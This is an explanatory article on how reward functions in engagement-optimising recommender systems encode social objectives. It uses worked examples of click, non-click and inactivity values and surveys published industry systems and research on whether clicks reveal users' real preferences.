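# How reward functions for engagement-optimising recommender systems encode social objectives

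## How a recommender learns from a reward

A recommender system chooses which items to show a user, and in what order. The items may be videos, posts, songs, news articles or products, and there are usually far too many for anyone to look through. The first recommenders appeared in the mid-1990s. One of them, GroupLens, asked readers of the Usenet discussion forum to rate posts with a single keystroke, and used the ratings of similar readers to predict which posts each person would like. Ratings proved hard to collect. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a write-up of a 2020 workshop of researchers, platform staff and journalists, recounts that designers turned instead to things users do anyway, such as clicking, buying, commenting and watching. Such measurable use of a service is usually called engagement.

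Engineers build many recommenders to maximise a number. The reward function is the rule that calculates that number from what happens after a recommendation. Whoever writes it must decide what value to give a video watched to the end, a video skipped, and a user putting the phone down. These decisions rank outcomes for the people who use the service, even when they look like technical choices about units or time steps.

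### The video app

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper that proposes public documents recording such choices, uses a hypothetical video app to explain the parts of a recommender. A video starts as soon as a user opens the app. She can swipe to skip to the next one, or watch to the end, after which the next one starts automatically. The app decides only which video comes next.

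That decision is the action. The state is the situation in which the app makes it, and ideally it summarises the past well enough to predict what will happen next. The app observes only part of the state. It knows which videos this user watched and skipped, but not that she is about to catch a bus. The policy is the rule the app uses to pick a video, based on what it has observed about her. She then watches or skips the video, and the app records a reward, such as the number of seconds she watched. The state also changes, because she has now seen that video and may be tired of its topic. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. Nobody can write that function down for a real person, which is a large part of why recommenders learn from data.

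A designer could write the policy by hand. Gilbert and colleagues give a simple example, which shows recent videos on the topic the user has most often watched to the end. They note that the user may get bored, and that the app never discovers topics she would like but has not yet encountered. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the designer fixes only the general form of the policy, a function from viewing history to next video with many adjustable parameters, and an algorithm sets the parameters by trial and error. In one common family of methods, the algorithm goes back over past choices and adjusts the parameters to make each choice more probable, in proportion to the reward that followed it. A good algorithm also explores, sometimes showing a video it has little data on instead of the one with the best record so far.

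"The reward that followed" hides a decision about how far ahead to count. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, give the standard form of the sum that the system tries to maximise from step *t* onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

In the app, the first term is the reward for the current video, the second is the reward for the video after it, and so on. The discount factor γ ranges from 0, where only the current video counts, to 1, and when it is close to 1, later videos count almost as much as the current one. It therefore largely sets the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards count when a policy is evaluated. A designer can also stop the sum after a fixed number of steps. Since nobody knows in advance what a user will do, the best policy is the one with the largest sum on average.

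In an invented example, the app can show a cliffhanger clip, which a typical user watches for 60 seconds before closing the app, or a cookery video, which she watches for 40 seconds before watching two more videos for 40 seconds each. With γ = 0, the clip scores 60 and the cookery video 40, so the best policy shows the clip. With γ = 0.9, the cookery video scores 40 + 36 + 32.4 = 108.4, so the best policy shows it instead. The ranking changes at a γ of about 0.37. The user is the same in both cases, and neither score measures which video she was gladder to have seen.

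Discounting can be steep in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system at the shopping site Taobao that used reinforcement learning to give new products a chance in the ranking, with steps of one day and a discount factor of 0.5. At that rate, a reward seven days later counts for 1/128 of the same reward today. A YouTube system discussed below had a reward horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Gilbert and colleagues stress that a longer horizon is not inherently better, because it lets the system take account of boredom but also learn to recognise when a user is about to leave and intervene.

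### Ranking, bandits and reinforcement learning

Most recommenders work differently from the app, and the most common design ranks items by predicted response. Engineers use records of past recommendations to fit a model that predicts how long a given user will watch a video or how likely she is to click on it. This is supervised learning: each record includes the user's actual response, and training only makes the predictions more accurate. People decide how the service uses those predictions, which is usually to show the items with the highest predictions or the highest weighted combination of several predictions.

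A bandit learns by one-step trial and error. It is named after the slot machine, because a gambler facing several arms has to find out which one pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. In a recommender, the bandit observes something about the user, picks an item, receives a reward and adjusts. Unlike a plain ranker, it explores. But it treats each occasion as independent, so its model does not allow the video shown now to affect which user arrives next or that user's frame of mind. Gilbert and colleagues see a certain safety in this, because an algorithm with no representation of how users change cannot plan to change them. Users may still change, but the algorithm does not account for it.

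Full reinforcement learning also accounts for the transition, valuing an action by the reward it brings now plus the reward it makes possible later. In the illustration, a ranker and a bandit would both choose the cliffhanger clip because its immediate reward is 60 seconds, against 40 for the cookery video. The bandit would have found those figures by trying both videos. Only a system that plans ahead, with a discount factor above 0.37, would choose the cookery video.

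Usage is looser than these definitions. Many practitioners count bandits as reinforcement learning, while Lin and colleagues left them out of their survey as distinct from it. Rawat describes a practical test in Horizon, Facebook's platform for building reinforcement learning systems, where a tool checks the logged data before any training. If nothing in the state helps to predict the next state, the problem isn't sequential and an ordinary predictive score works just as well. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, a bandit is enough. Facebook's engineers used Horizon to decide whether to send or drop a notification. They had reason to plan ahead because much of a notification's value arrives long after the decision to send it.

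What a recommender learns depends on its training records as well as its reward, and an earlier policy determined which items those records cover. Rawat describes a simulation from a 2019 paper by Minmin Chen and colleagues at YouTube, in which ten items were worth 1 to 10 points and the old policy had shown the worst items most. A learner trained on those records without correction settled on the middling items and missed the best one. When the researchers kept the same reward function but reweighted each record to correct for the old policy's skew, the learner found the best item. In live use, the same correction nearly tripled nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks.

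### Reward without reinforcement learning

Even a service that only ranks by prediction has a reward function in effect. Engineers build a new version of the ranker and run an A/B test, in which a random subset of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. They keep whichever version scores higher on a chosen metric, then start again. Over a year or two, this amounts to trial and error in which the product team acts as the learning algorithm, each version is an action and the metric is the reward. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL".

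The metric also sets a time horizon. In the illustration, a team that measures seconds watched per video keeps the version that shows the clip (60 against 40), while a team that measures seconds watched per visit keeps the version that shows the cookery video (120 against 60). The two teams have made opposite choices about how much the next few minutes should count, even though neither explicitly set a discount factor.

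This approach is nearly universal in published work. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, reviewed 228 industry papers from 2020 to 2024, including only those that reported a live A/B test. They describe adoption as depending on business results (revenue, engagement and efficiency). At the scale of these services, a 1% gain can be worth a great deal of money, so small differences in a metric decide which version millions of people get.

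Companies have also begun to automate the team's work. *AgentX* (2026) describes a production system in which AI agents propose changes to a recommender, write the code, run the A/B tests and apply what they learn to the next round, with guardrail metrics that can veto a change. *AutoLR* (2026) leaves online tests and full rollout under human authority. It also reports a failure that can occur in any such loop, in which a change that looks better by chance becomes the new baseline and nobody can reproduce the apparent progress. Once people leave the inner loop, they express their view of what the recommender is for mainly through the metric.

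### Reward, metric, interest and social objective

Arguments about engagement often run together four things that can come apart. The reward is the number inside the training computation. A business metric is a number by which the company judges its product, such as daily watch-time or sales. Horizon keeps these two separate in a way that makes the relation easy to see. For each decision it stores a list of business metrics, *M*, and no reward. Engineers supply a list of weights, *w*, when training begins, and the reward is the weighted sum:

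$$R_t = w^{\top} M_t$$

For notifications, the metrics covered the person's activity, their interactions and the sending of notifications, so that a penalty on sending could limit the volume. Weighting the same records differently gives a different reward, so an engineer can change what the system optimises for without collecting new data.

Recommendations serve a user's interest when they benefit her in her own judgment. Gilbert and colleagues remark that Twitter's users presumably did not come to maximise their time on the site. Clicks and minutes of viewing are proxies that engineers measure and optimise in place of that interest. In an example from Partnership on AI, early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader found the article valuable, but clickbait attracts clicks without providing that value. Engagement is not an arbitrary proxy, because a service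 without any has no users, whether it is funded by advertising, subscriptions or donations. The workshop's report found that engagement was the dominant measure even at public-interest organisations like the BBC.

A social objective is a state of users or society that a reward function favours, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if the reward is one point per second watched, a person who watches for two hours counts twice as much as a person who watches for one, and the total reward is highest when everyone spends as much of the day as possible in the app. This is true even if nobody at the company thinks that outcome would be good. Gilbert and colleagues write that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy", which is hard to dispute when the reward applies to a large share of a country's population.

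Two of a company's own metrics can move in opposite directions. Rawat reports that in live tests of the YouTube system, one change to the training method raised the time people spent watching by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos they viewed by 0.16%. An earlier change had raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, with no significant change in watching time. Someone has to decide whether one long viewing is worth more than several short ones before calling either change an improvement, and YouTube judged the system on watching time.

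### How far large services use reinforcement learning

In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues wrote that Twitter, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat matched content to users by supervised learning with a very short horizon. They attributed this to catalogues of millions of items, human behaviour that depends on things no app can measure, and models too large to retrain more than about once a day. More recent surveys suggest that reinforcement learning has a firm but limited place in the industry. Zou and Sun still describe industrial practice as relying primarily on supervised learning. They call reinforcement learning the "mainstream approach" for balancing short-term against long-term goals, but they are describing systems built to prompt purchases and bookings, not video or news feeds.

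Rawat applies a stricter standard, which does not count results from simulators or old records as deployment, and concludes that field applications "are rare, and few have adequate documentation". Companies that use reinforcement learning generally confine it to one component of a system that already works. YouTube's learned policy was one of several programs that selected candidate videos. A separate model then scored the pooled list and built the page. The reported gains in watching time were below 1%, and the tests did not show whether planning ahead had produced them, so even this much-cited case is weak evidence that long-horizon optimisation is worthwhile.

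Some widely deployed reinforcement learning systems do something other than choose what people see. *MaRCA* (2025) reports one that allocates computing power for all the traffic of a large recommender, hundreds of billions of requests a day. At Pinterest, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes a learner that adjusts the ranking formula for advertisements, a task closer to choosing what appears on the page. People still choose the reward that the learner uses to judge a formula. The paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning brings "added risk and complexity for product management" at this scale.

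Published papers cannot establish how much of any feed a learned policy controls, because companies choose what to publish and surveys miss the methods they don't disclose. Even the better-documented cases are incomplete. The YouTube paper did not compare discount factors and reported no explicit guardrails for safety, quality or diversity. Large services mostly do not disclose the rewards, weights and discount factors they train with today.

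## How the values of a click, a non-click and inactivity decide what is shown

An invented example shows how the values given to three responses decide which item a recommender picks. A news app shows each reader one story, which can be a specialist article, a bland article or an alarming headline. The reader opens it (a click), passes over it and keeps using the app (a non-click), or doesn't respond at all (inactivity). The app has the exact probability of each response to each story. It optimises only one step ahead, so the discount factor has no effect.

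The expected reward of a story is the chance of each response multiplied by the reward for that response, added up:

$$E = p_c r_c + p_n r_n + p_i r_i$$

The subscripts stand for click, non-click and inactivity. The scheme (1, −1, 0), for example, scores a click as 1, a non-click as −1 and inactivity as 0. The table shows the probability of each response to each story and the story's expected reward under four schemes, with the highest expected reward under each scheme in bold.

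| Story | Click | Non-click | Inactivity | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: specialist article | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.30** | −0.30 | 0.20 | **−0.40** |
| B: bland article | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | **0.00** | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| C: alarming headline | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.50 | **0.25** | −0.50 |

Under (1, −1, 0), for example, the specialist article scores 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. The bland article scores 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 and wins, although fewer readers open it than either of the others. Every story wins under at least one scheme. No scheme assigns a value to specialism, blandness or alarm, so these qualities affect what the app shows only through the responses that go with them.

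### Why two of the schemes agree

Rewards of (1, −1, −1) for a click, a non-click and inactivity select the same story as (1, 0, 0), even though they penalise non-clicks and inactivity. Doubling each reward in (1, 0, 0) and then subtracting 1 gives (1, −1, −1). Doubling the rewards doubles every story's score, which keeps the stories in the same order. Subtracting 1 from each reward also keeps the order, because each reader gives exactly one of the three responses, so their probabilities sum to 1 and every score falls by exactly 1. Scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 become −0.40, −0.60 and −0.50.

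The same holds for any constant and any positive multiplier. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions here, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. A designer can therefore set inactivity to 0 and a click to 1 without affecting any one-step choice, provided a click is worth more than inactivity. (If it were worth less, the rescaling would mean dividing by a negative number, which reverses the ranking.) Only the position of a non-click on that scale remains:

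$$\rho = \frac{r_n - r_i}{r_c - r_i}$$

A story's score is then the chance of a click plus ρ times the chance of a non-click. The specialist article scores 0.30 + 0.60ρ, the bland one 0.20 + 0.20ρ and the headline 0.25 + 0.75ρ.

With 100 readers, the specialist article would get 10 more clicks than the bland one and 40 more non-clicks. The bland article therefore wins if each non-click subtracts more than a quarter of the value a click adds, which means ρ is below −1/4. The headline would get 5 fewer clicks than the specialist article and 15 more non-clicks, so it wins if each non-click is worth more than a third of a click, which means ρ is above 1/3. The specialist article wins when ρ is between −1/4 and 1/3. The bland article and the headline tie at −1/11, but the specialist article beats both there.

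The scheme (1, −1, 0) has a ρ of −1, and (1, 0, −1) has a ρ of 1/2. Both (1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, −1) have a ρ of 0. Much smaller penalties would have the same effect. If a click is worth 1 and inactivity 0, the system shows the bland article once a non-click is worth less than −0.25. If a click is worth 1 and a non-click 0, it shows the headline once inactivity is worth less than −0.5.

These thresholds depend on the three stories chosen, but with any set, raising ρ adds most to the scores of the items that most often get a non-click. At ρ = 1, a click and a non-click count the same, so the best item is the one that least often leads to inactivity.

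The argument also holds only if every option leads to one of the listed responses. Suppose the app can also show nothing, which earns 0. Under (1, 0, 0) it shows the specialist article, because 0.30 is more than 0. Under (1, −1, −1) the best story scores −0.40, so the app shows nothing, even though ρ is 0 in both cases. Adding a constant to the values can also change what the app shows when the reward accumulates over a session whose length can vary.

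Notification systems often have the option of sending nothing. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one in full use at Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app. Each time the system runs, it decides whether to send a notification and when to run again. It receives a reward of 0 if a user stays inactive and a one-time reward of 1 if the user becomes active. If a user switches notifications off, an adjustable weight is subtracted from the reward. The engineers trained the system on weights from 0 to 1 so that they could change the weight later without retraining. At a weight of 1, one user who switches notifications off cancels out one who becomes active, while at 0.1 it takes ten users switching them off to do so.

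This reward does not directly penalise an ignored notification. In a live test, the system raised the number of days users were active by 0.28% and lowered the rate at which they switched notifications off by 1.9%, compared with the previous system. Because both measures improved, the result does not help decide how many more users switching notifications off would be acceptable in exchange for an extra active day.

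### What the designer has decided

Let ρ be the value of a non-click when a click is worth 1 and inactivity is worth 0. At ρ = 1/2, a certain non-click is worth as much as an equal chance of a click or inactivity. At ρ = −1, a non-click cancels a click, so a story that leaves ten readers inactive scores higher (0) than one that gets four clicks and six non-clicks (−2).

The scheme that selects the bland article gives a non-click a lower value than inactivity. A service might reasonably want to avoid non-clicks, because a reader who passes over a story has spent a moment on something she didn't want. In the example, the policy avoids them by choosing an article that 60% of readers ignore.

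The scheme that selects the alarming headline assigns a lower value to inactivity than to a non-click. A service that depends on people being present could defend that too, especially if inactivity often means that the reader has left. But the scheme selects a story that three quarters of readers pass over, instead of an article that more of them would open. Someone who adds a penalty for inactivity probably sees it as a way to keep readers interested, and may never consider what kind of item avoids the penalty most reliably.

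Values of (1, 0, 0) for a click, a non-click and inactivity also reflect a view about readers, because they make a non-click and inactivity equally bad. That view depends partly on what a non-click means.

More data would not settle the choice between these schemes. It could correct the 0.30 or the 0.60 in the table, but all four calculations use the same chances and differ only in the value they assign to each response. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on aligning recommenders with human values, notes that even system designers often cannot tell what values their metrics represent, because optimisation can produce counter-intuitive behaviour. The effects of a penalty are quick to work out for three stories with known chances, but a designer working with millions of items and estimated chances may learn what it favours only by running the system.

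### The numbers in published systems

Researchers were assigning values of this kind well before the current generation of recommenders. *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented DEERS, a system trained and tested on a million logged shopping sessions from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The reward was 0 when a shopper skipped an item, 1 for a click and 5 for an order. There was no outcome for inactivity. The same algebra applies with three outcomes, and the only substantive choice in these numbers is that an order is worth five clicks. For example, an item that 2% of shoppers order and nobody else clicks on would tie with an item that 10% click on and nobody orders.

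DEERS was designed to learn from skips, but it gave a skip a reward of 0, so the reward counted a skip only as the absence of a click or an order. Zhao and colleagues put the skips into the state instead, where they helped to predict what the shopper would do next. The network received the last ten items she had skipped alongside the last ten she had clicked on or ordered. An extra term in training pushed apart the estimated values of a chosen item and a skipped one from the same category.

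Current work also separates what a system observes from what it is rewarded for. In *Ranking Bandits for Carousel Interfaces with Observable Browsing Depth* (2026), the learner shows a ranked row of items and its reward is the number of clicks. An item that the user saw but didn't click adds 0, and so does an item that she never reached. The difference between the two affects the estimate of how attractive an item is, because she could only have clicked an item she saw, but it doesn't affect the reward. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a mathematical model of a platform whose users' opinions can drift, uses a simpler reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

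Systems that distinguish more responses have to set more exchange rates, and published values for the same gesture differ widely. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, trained a music recommender on a large public dataset. The reward for a track is 1 if the listener likes it, plus a tenth of the share of the track that she hears:

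$$r_t = \mathbb{1}\{\text{like}_t\} + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\text{ratio}_t$$

The reward runs from 0 to 1.1, and a like is worth ten complete listens. If one listener in ten likes a track and hears it to the end while the other nine skip it at once, the track averages 0.11. A track that everyone plays to the end but nobody likes averages 0.10, so it ranks lower.

*Reinforcing User Interest Evolution in Multi-Scenario Learning for recommender systems* (2025) gives 1 for a click, 3 for a follow, 3 for a like and 2 for a share, which makes a like worth three clicks. At Kuaishou, another Chinese short-video service, a like earns less than ordinary viewing. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HGenPush*, describe a system deployed there that selects videos for notifications. Part of its training uses what the user does after tapping one:

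| Response to a video | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Plays it for long enough to count as valid, enters the author's profile, or lingers on the comments | +2 |
| Likes, follows, shares or comments | +1 |
| Plays it only briefly | −2 |
| Marks it as disliked | −5 |
| Reports it | −10 |

A video's reward is the sum of the changes in every row that applies, so a valid play with a like earns 3. A like is worth half as much as a valid play, and a report cancels five valid plays. This reward does not count users who never tap the notification.

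A like may well mean more on a music service than in a video feed, but none of the three papers makes this argument where it sets out its values. Readers therefore cannot tell whether there is a reason for valuing a like at ten complete listens or at half a valid play.

HGenPush's training is also unaffected by shifting or scaling the rewards, because the system subtracts the session's average from each reward and divides by the spread before using them. Doubling every value in the table, or adding a point to each video's total, would therefore change nothing. Adding a point to every row would make a difference, because a video that the user both played and liked would gain two points. Whether a score counts for or against a video depends on the other scores in the session, so 2 points count against a video when the average is 3.

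*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different Kuaishou system, which leaves the rewards as they are. It compares how long a user played a video with how long she has played other videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter on this measure get +1, unless she gave explicit negative feedback, such as a dislike. Videos with such feedback get −1, and all others get 0. One dislike therefore cancels one top-quarter play, whereas in HGenPush it cancels two and a half valid plays. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different thresholds for a good play and process the rewards differently, but Kuaishou has evidently not settled on a single penalty for a dislike.

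OneRec-V2 leaves videos with a reward of zero out of its training. Adding 1 to all three values would raise a strong play from 1 to 2, a dislike from −1 to 0 and anything in between from 0 to 1. The designers' preferences among the responses would be the same, but training would now push the model towards repeating videos that users had watched without much interest, and it would learn nothing from dislikes. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the best one-step choice, but a particular training method may no longer be able to find it.

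### The reasons that designers give

Lin and colleagues list defining the reward among the main challenges in this field, and published explanations of particular values tend to be short. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they set rewards of 0, 1 and 5 "empirically". Their sensitivity tests varied the strength of the extra training term and the number of remembered items, but not the rewards. They then scored their system, DEERS, in simulated sessions by the total reward it collected, using the same reward values it had trained on. This test can show that DEERS is good at pursuing orders when each is worth five clicks, but not that 5 was a better choice than 2 or 20.

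Liang and colleagues explain their table in one sentence, saying that it encourages engaging content and discourages videos that are poor or that users dislike. In a live test, the reward as a whole raised the rate at which users forwarded videos by 7.57%, likes by 0.75% and complete plays by 0.90%, compared with training on clicks alone. This is decent evidence for using what happens after the click, particularly as Liang and colleagues blame click-only training for clickbait. They did not try other values, so the test doesn't show whether 5 is the right penalty for a dislike.

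In *RecoMind*, a system from Pinterest, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose a reward that adds up the predicted chances of all possible responses, and suggest weighting each by its relative importance. In their experiments, the reward was only the predicted chance that the user would save the video, so watching or hiding it earned nothing directly. Their reason is that a save indicates approval and interest.

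Ben Ayed and colleagues tested the system on 40 million users against a version that ranked videos by the same predicted chance of a save but did not plan ahead. Saves, the rewarded response, rose least, by 3.69%, while videos watched rose by 8.85% and watches of at least 10 seconds by 15.81%. Both versions valued a save, so the test measures the benefit of planning ahead, not whether a save was the right thing to value. They also compared two forms of reward in simulation. The learner improved steadily when the reward was a predicted probability but made no progress over 500,000 samples when it was 0 or 1, so designers may choose a reward partly because a system can learn from it.

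*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives the most explicit justification. It favours playing time because every video generates some, and because playing time correlates closely with the company's most important metrics, including time spent in the app. Live tests support this reasoning, but they also show how much the results depend on things other than the reward values. Two tests used the same reward values but different training records. With records from the older recommendation pipeline only, time in Kuaishou's main app rose by 0.165% and comments fell by 5.0%. With records from the new system included as well, time in the app rose by 0.227% and comments rose by 6.4%.

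A designer can at least test how sensitive a system is to its reward values. *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2020) reports an experiment that varied the ratio between the rewards for a purchase and a click on two shopping datasets. Raising the ratio improved the model's predictions of purchases up to a point, after which they got worse, possibly because large differences between rewards made training unstable. Predictions of clicks held steady at first and then also got worse. So the ratio changes what a trained model favours, as in the three-story example, but the effect does not keep growing as the ratio rises.

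Designers can also check whether a reward ranks items in the intended order before any system optimises it. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a large consumer marketplace that was testing about five versions of a push notification, using a same-day signal as the reward. Across the messages, the signal's correlation with conversion was about −0.8, so the reward favoured the messages that converted worst. The signal had seemed a sensible stand-in for conversion because users who produced it were more likely to convert. Counting responses over a longer period made the correlation across messages positive.

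The mistake is easy to make because a pattern across users need not hold across messages. Keen shoppers might respond quickly and buy more whichever message they get, but a recommender can choose only what to send, not who its users are. The marketplace had assigned the messages almost evenly at random, so its existing records were enough to expose the problem. The check requires an agreed outcome to compare the reward with, which here was conversion.

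## What clicks and non-clicks say about what users want

The marketplace knew what its notifications were for, so it could check its reward against conversion. A news app or video feed has no sales figure to show whether an article was worth reading or a video worth watching, and its designers usually judge this by clicks.

Clicks reveal what users want only if users know what they are choosing when they click and would stand by the choice afterwards. If the recommender also learns from non-clicks, the things users don't click must be things they don't want. The usual defence of click rewards depends on these conditions. It holds that people choose what they value and that a click is a choice, so a recommender that gets more clicks serves its users better. Economists call inferring preferences from choices revealed preference. This approach lets designers avoid deciding for users what is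 good for them, and it needs only records that the service already has.

### What a reader chooses when she clicks

Readers decide whether to tap a headline based on a few words and a picture, before they have read the article. Clickbait exploits this. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, attribute its success to biases such as the curiosity gap, the pull of a story whose ending the headline holds back. A headline that withholds the result of a match attracts people who want the result, including some who will be annoyed to find it in the ninth paragraph. The click is recorded whether or not the reader is annoyed, so a recommender rewarded for clicks shows annoyed readers more headlines of the same kind.

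*Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (Lu, Zhang and Ma, 2018) reports a laboratory study of people reading news on their phones. Clicks did not match the readers' preferences, which often changed. A reader could want an article before opening it, think less of it after reading it, and judge it differently again at the end of the task. These changes were closely related to the article's quality, which readers can't assess until they have clicked.

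Clicks also depend on where an item appears, because people can only click on what they see:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{seen})$$

Suppose 90% of users see the article at the top of a page and 10% of those open it, so 9% of all users click on it. Only 20% see an article further down, but 30% of those open it, so 6% of all users click on it. The top article gets more clicks, even though people who saw the lower one were three times as likely to open it. A recommender that learns from total clicks will keep the articles in the same order, and the next month's clicks will seem to confirm that this order is right.

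### From clicks to time spent

Many services now look at what happens after the click. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, an earlier workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, gives the usual industry standard for a meaningful click as 30 seconds or more on the page. This excludes clicks from readers who immediately realise that a headline misled them and leave. It also excludes a click from a reader who finds what she needs in ten seconds, but counts one from a reader who spends two minutes searching a badly written recipe for the oven temperature.

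Maghakian and colleagues point out that the right threshold varies with a page's topic, readability and length. Music services have the same difficulty. *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes a bandit at a popular streaming service that used one fixed threshold to count each recommendation as a success or a failure, regardless of the listener or the music. For news, *User Modeling with Click Preference and Reading Satisfaction for News Recommendation* proposes measuring satisfaction by reading speed, which accounts for an article's length. Kuaishou also corrects for length by comparing each play with the user's other plays of similar-length videos.

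These corrections make time a fairer measure of attention, but they don't show why someone stayed. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that long use can reflect frustration, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

### Do users dislike half of what they click?

Maghakian and colleagues also claim in their workshop paper that, in laboratory studies of news reading and Spotify listening sessions, users disliked half of the content they had clicked on. If so, a click would be almost no evidence of whether someone liked an item. The paper cites Lu, Zhang and Ma for the news finding, and *Leveraging Post-click Feedback for Content Recommendations* by Wen, Yang and Estrin (2019) for the Spotify finding.

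In the Spotify finding, "disliked" appears to mean "skipped". The code that Wen and colleagues published with their paper uses random samples from two public datasets, one of Spotify sessions and one of short videos from ByteDance. It treats a completed item as a positive response and a skipped item as a negative one. The finding therefore does not seem to come from a laboratory or from asking users what they disliked.

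The Spotify records are probably from *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019), which covers 160 million sessions of ordinary listening over eight weeks. The word "clicked" is also doubtful, because these sessions came from radio, personalised mixes, popular playlists and users' own collections, where the next track often starts by itself. The share of skips also depends on the definition of a skip, since the records distinguish tracks played very briefly, briefly, mostly and in full. The paper reports that listeners did not skip only 34% to 35% of tracks, so an analyst could get a skip rate well above half from the same kind of data.

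Brost and colleagues found that listeners were least likely to skip a track that had started because the previous one finished, and more likely to skip one they had picked themselves. They suggest that some people were listening passively and would have let any track play. A completed track can therefore be a sign of inattention as well as enjoyment, which makes it harder to treat completion as a revealed preference.

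A skip is some evidence of dislike. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) examined how a model trained on data from the music service Pandora represented skips, thumbs-down and thumbs-up. Skips had a similarity of 0.82 to thumbs-down and 0.16 to thumbs-up, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. But the representations of skips and thumbs-down were not identical, and a listener may well give a song a thumbs-up and then skip it. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) calls this sort of feedback noisy, although the company counts a skip, usually before the 30-second mark, as negative.

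In their later paper, Maghakian and colleagues leave out the Spotify claim. For the news study, they report that 15% of the time, users would click on articles they strongly disliked. This could mean that 15% of clicks went to such articles, or that users clicked on 15% of the such articles they saw. The figure covers only strong dislike, so it doesn't contradict the earlier figure, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss clicks.

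### Clicks that users regret

Zou and colleagues studied regretted clicks more directly. They call it "hesitation" when a user isn't sure whether an item interests her and has to spend effort finding out, and "tolerance" when she carries on with an item after realising she doesn't want it.

Two surveys run through CSDN, a Chinese community for software developers, received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. Of those asked, 94% had hesitated over a recommendation, which is not very surprising because the question was whether they had ever done so. More usefully, 90% agreed that clicking on a product and going no further implies a lack of real interest, and 88% agreed that skimming or speeding through a video implies the same. 59% felt frustrated, or felt they had wasted their time, after spending a long time on something that turned out not to interest them. 70% said they would eventually leave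 a platform where this kept happening, though people are not very good at predicting whether they will leave.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the effect in behaviour. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted how many items each user clicked on without buying them or saving them to a cart or favourites. Users with high counts in one week were more likely to click on fewer items the next. This is weak evidence, because if most clicks in an online shop lead no further, the count is close to a count of all clicks, and people who click on unusually many items one week will tend to click on fewer the next, whatever they thought of them. On Kuaishou, people who watched a smaller share of each video also became less active. That comparison avoids this problem, but boredom with the app could cause both.

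The strongest part of the study is a live experiment on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of active users. The platform's ranking model had treated every click as a positive example. Zou and colleagues kept that label only if the user went on to watch more of the video than her own average percentage. They labelled the other clicks as tolerance and tried two ways of handling them. One was to treat them as negative examples, just like non-clicks. The other was to keep them as weak positives, by training the model to minimise

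$$L = -\sum_{\text{positive}} \log \hat{y} \;-\; \sum_{\text{tolerance}} \beta \log \hat{y} \;-\; \sum_{\text{non-click}} \log (1 - \hat{y})$$

Here ŷ is the model's prediction for a user and a video. The first two sums push predictions up and the third pushes them down. The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the further a user's viewing fell below her average, so a video she watched for almost her usual share counts almost as a full positive.

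They tested each method on two groups of 80,000 users for seven days, with control groups of similar size:

| Treatment of tolerance clicks | Group | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Negative | 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak positive | 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak positive | 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Next-day retention is the share of one day's active users who return the next day. The published results have no margins of error, and the four averages are small compared with the daily variation, which ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. Still, all four averages are positive, and retention was higher than in the control group in 21 of the 28 daily comparisons. There is probably a small real gain, but the results are too noisy to tell which method is better.

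Time on the platform fell in three of the four groups, so a product team that judged the new labels by viewing time would probably have rejected them. Zou and colleagues think users had been wasting most of the lost time. That is plausible, but they did not measure satisfaction. Their threshold is also rough because it is each user's own average, so some of a user's clicks will always fall below it, even if the user enjoys everything they open.

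### When impulse and judgement disagree

Even with better records of what users do after a click, a platform would still be assuming that people choose what they value. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of what happens when they don't. The user in the model has impulsive preferences, which concern only what comes next on the screen, and considered preferences, which also take into account other uses of her time. When an item appeals to her impulses, she carries on, even if on reflection she would rather stop. The platform is altruistic and tries to maximise the value she gets according to her considered preferences, but it can observe only how much she uses the service.

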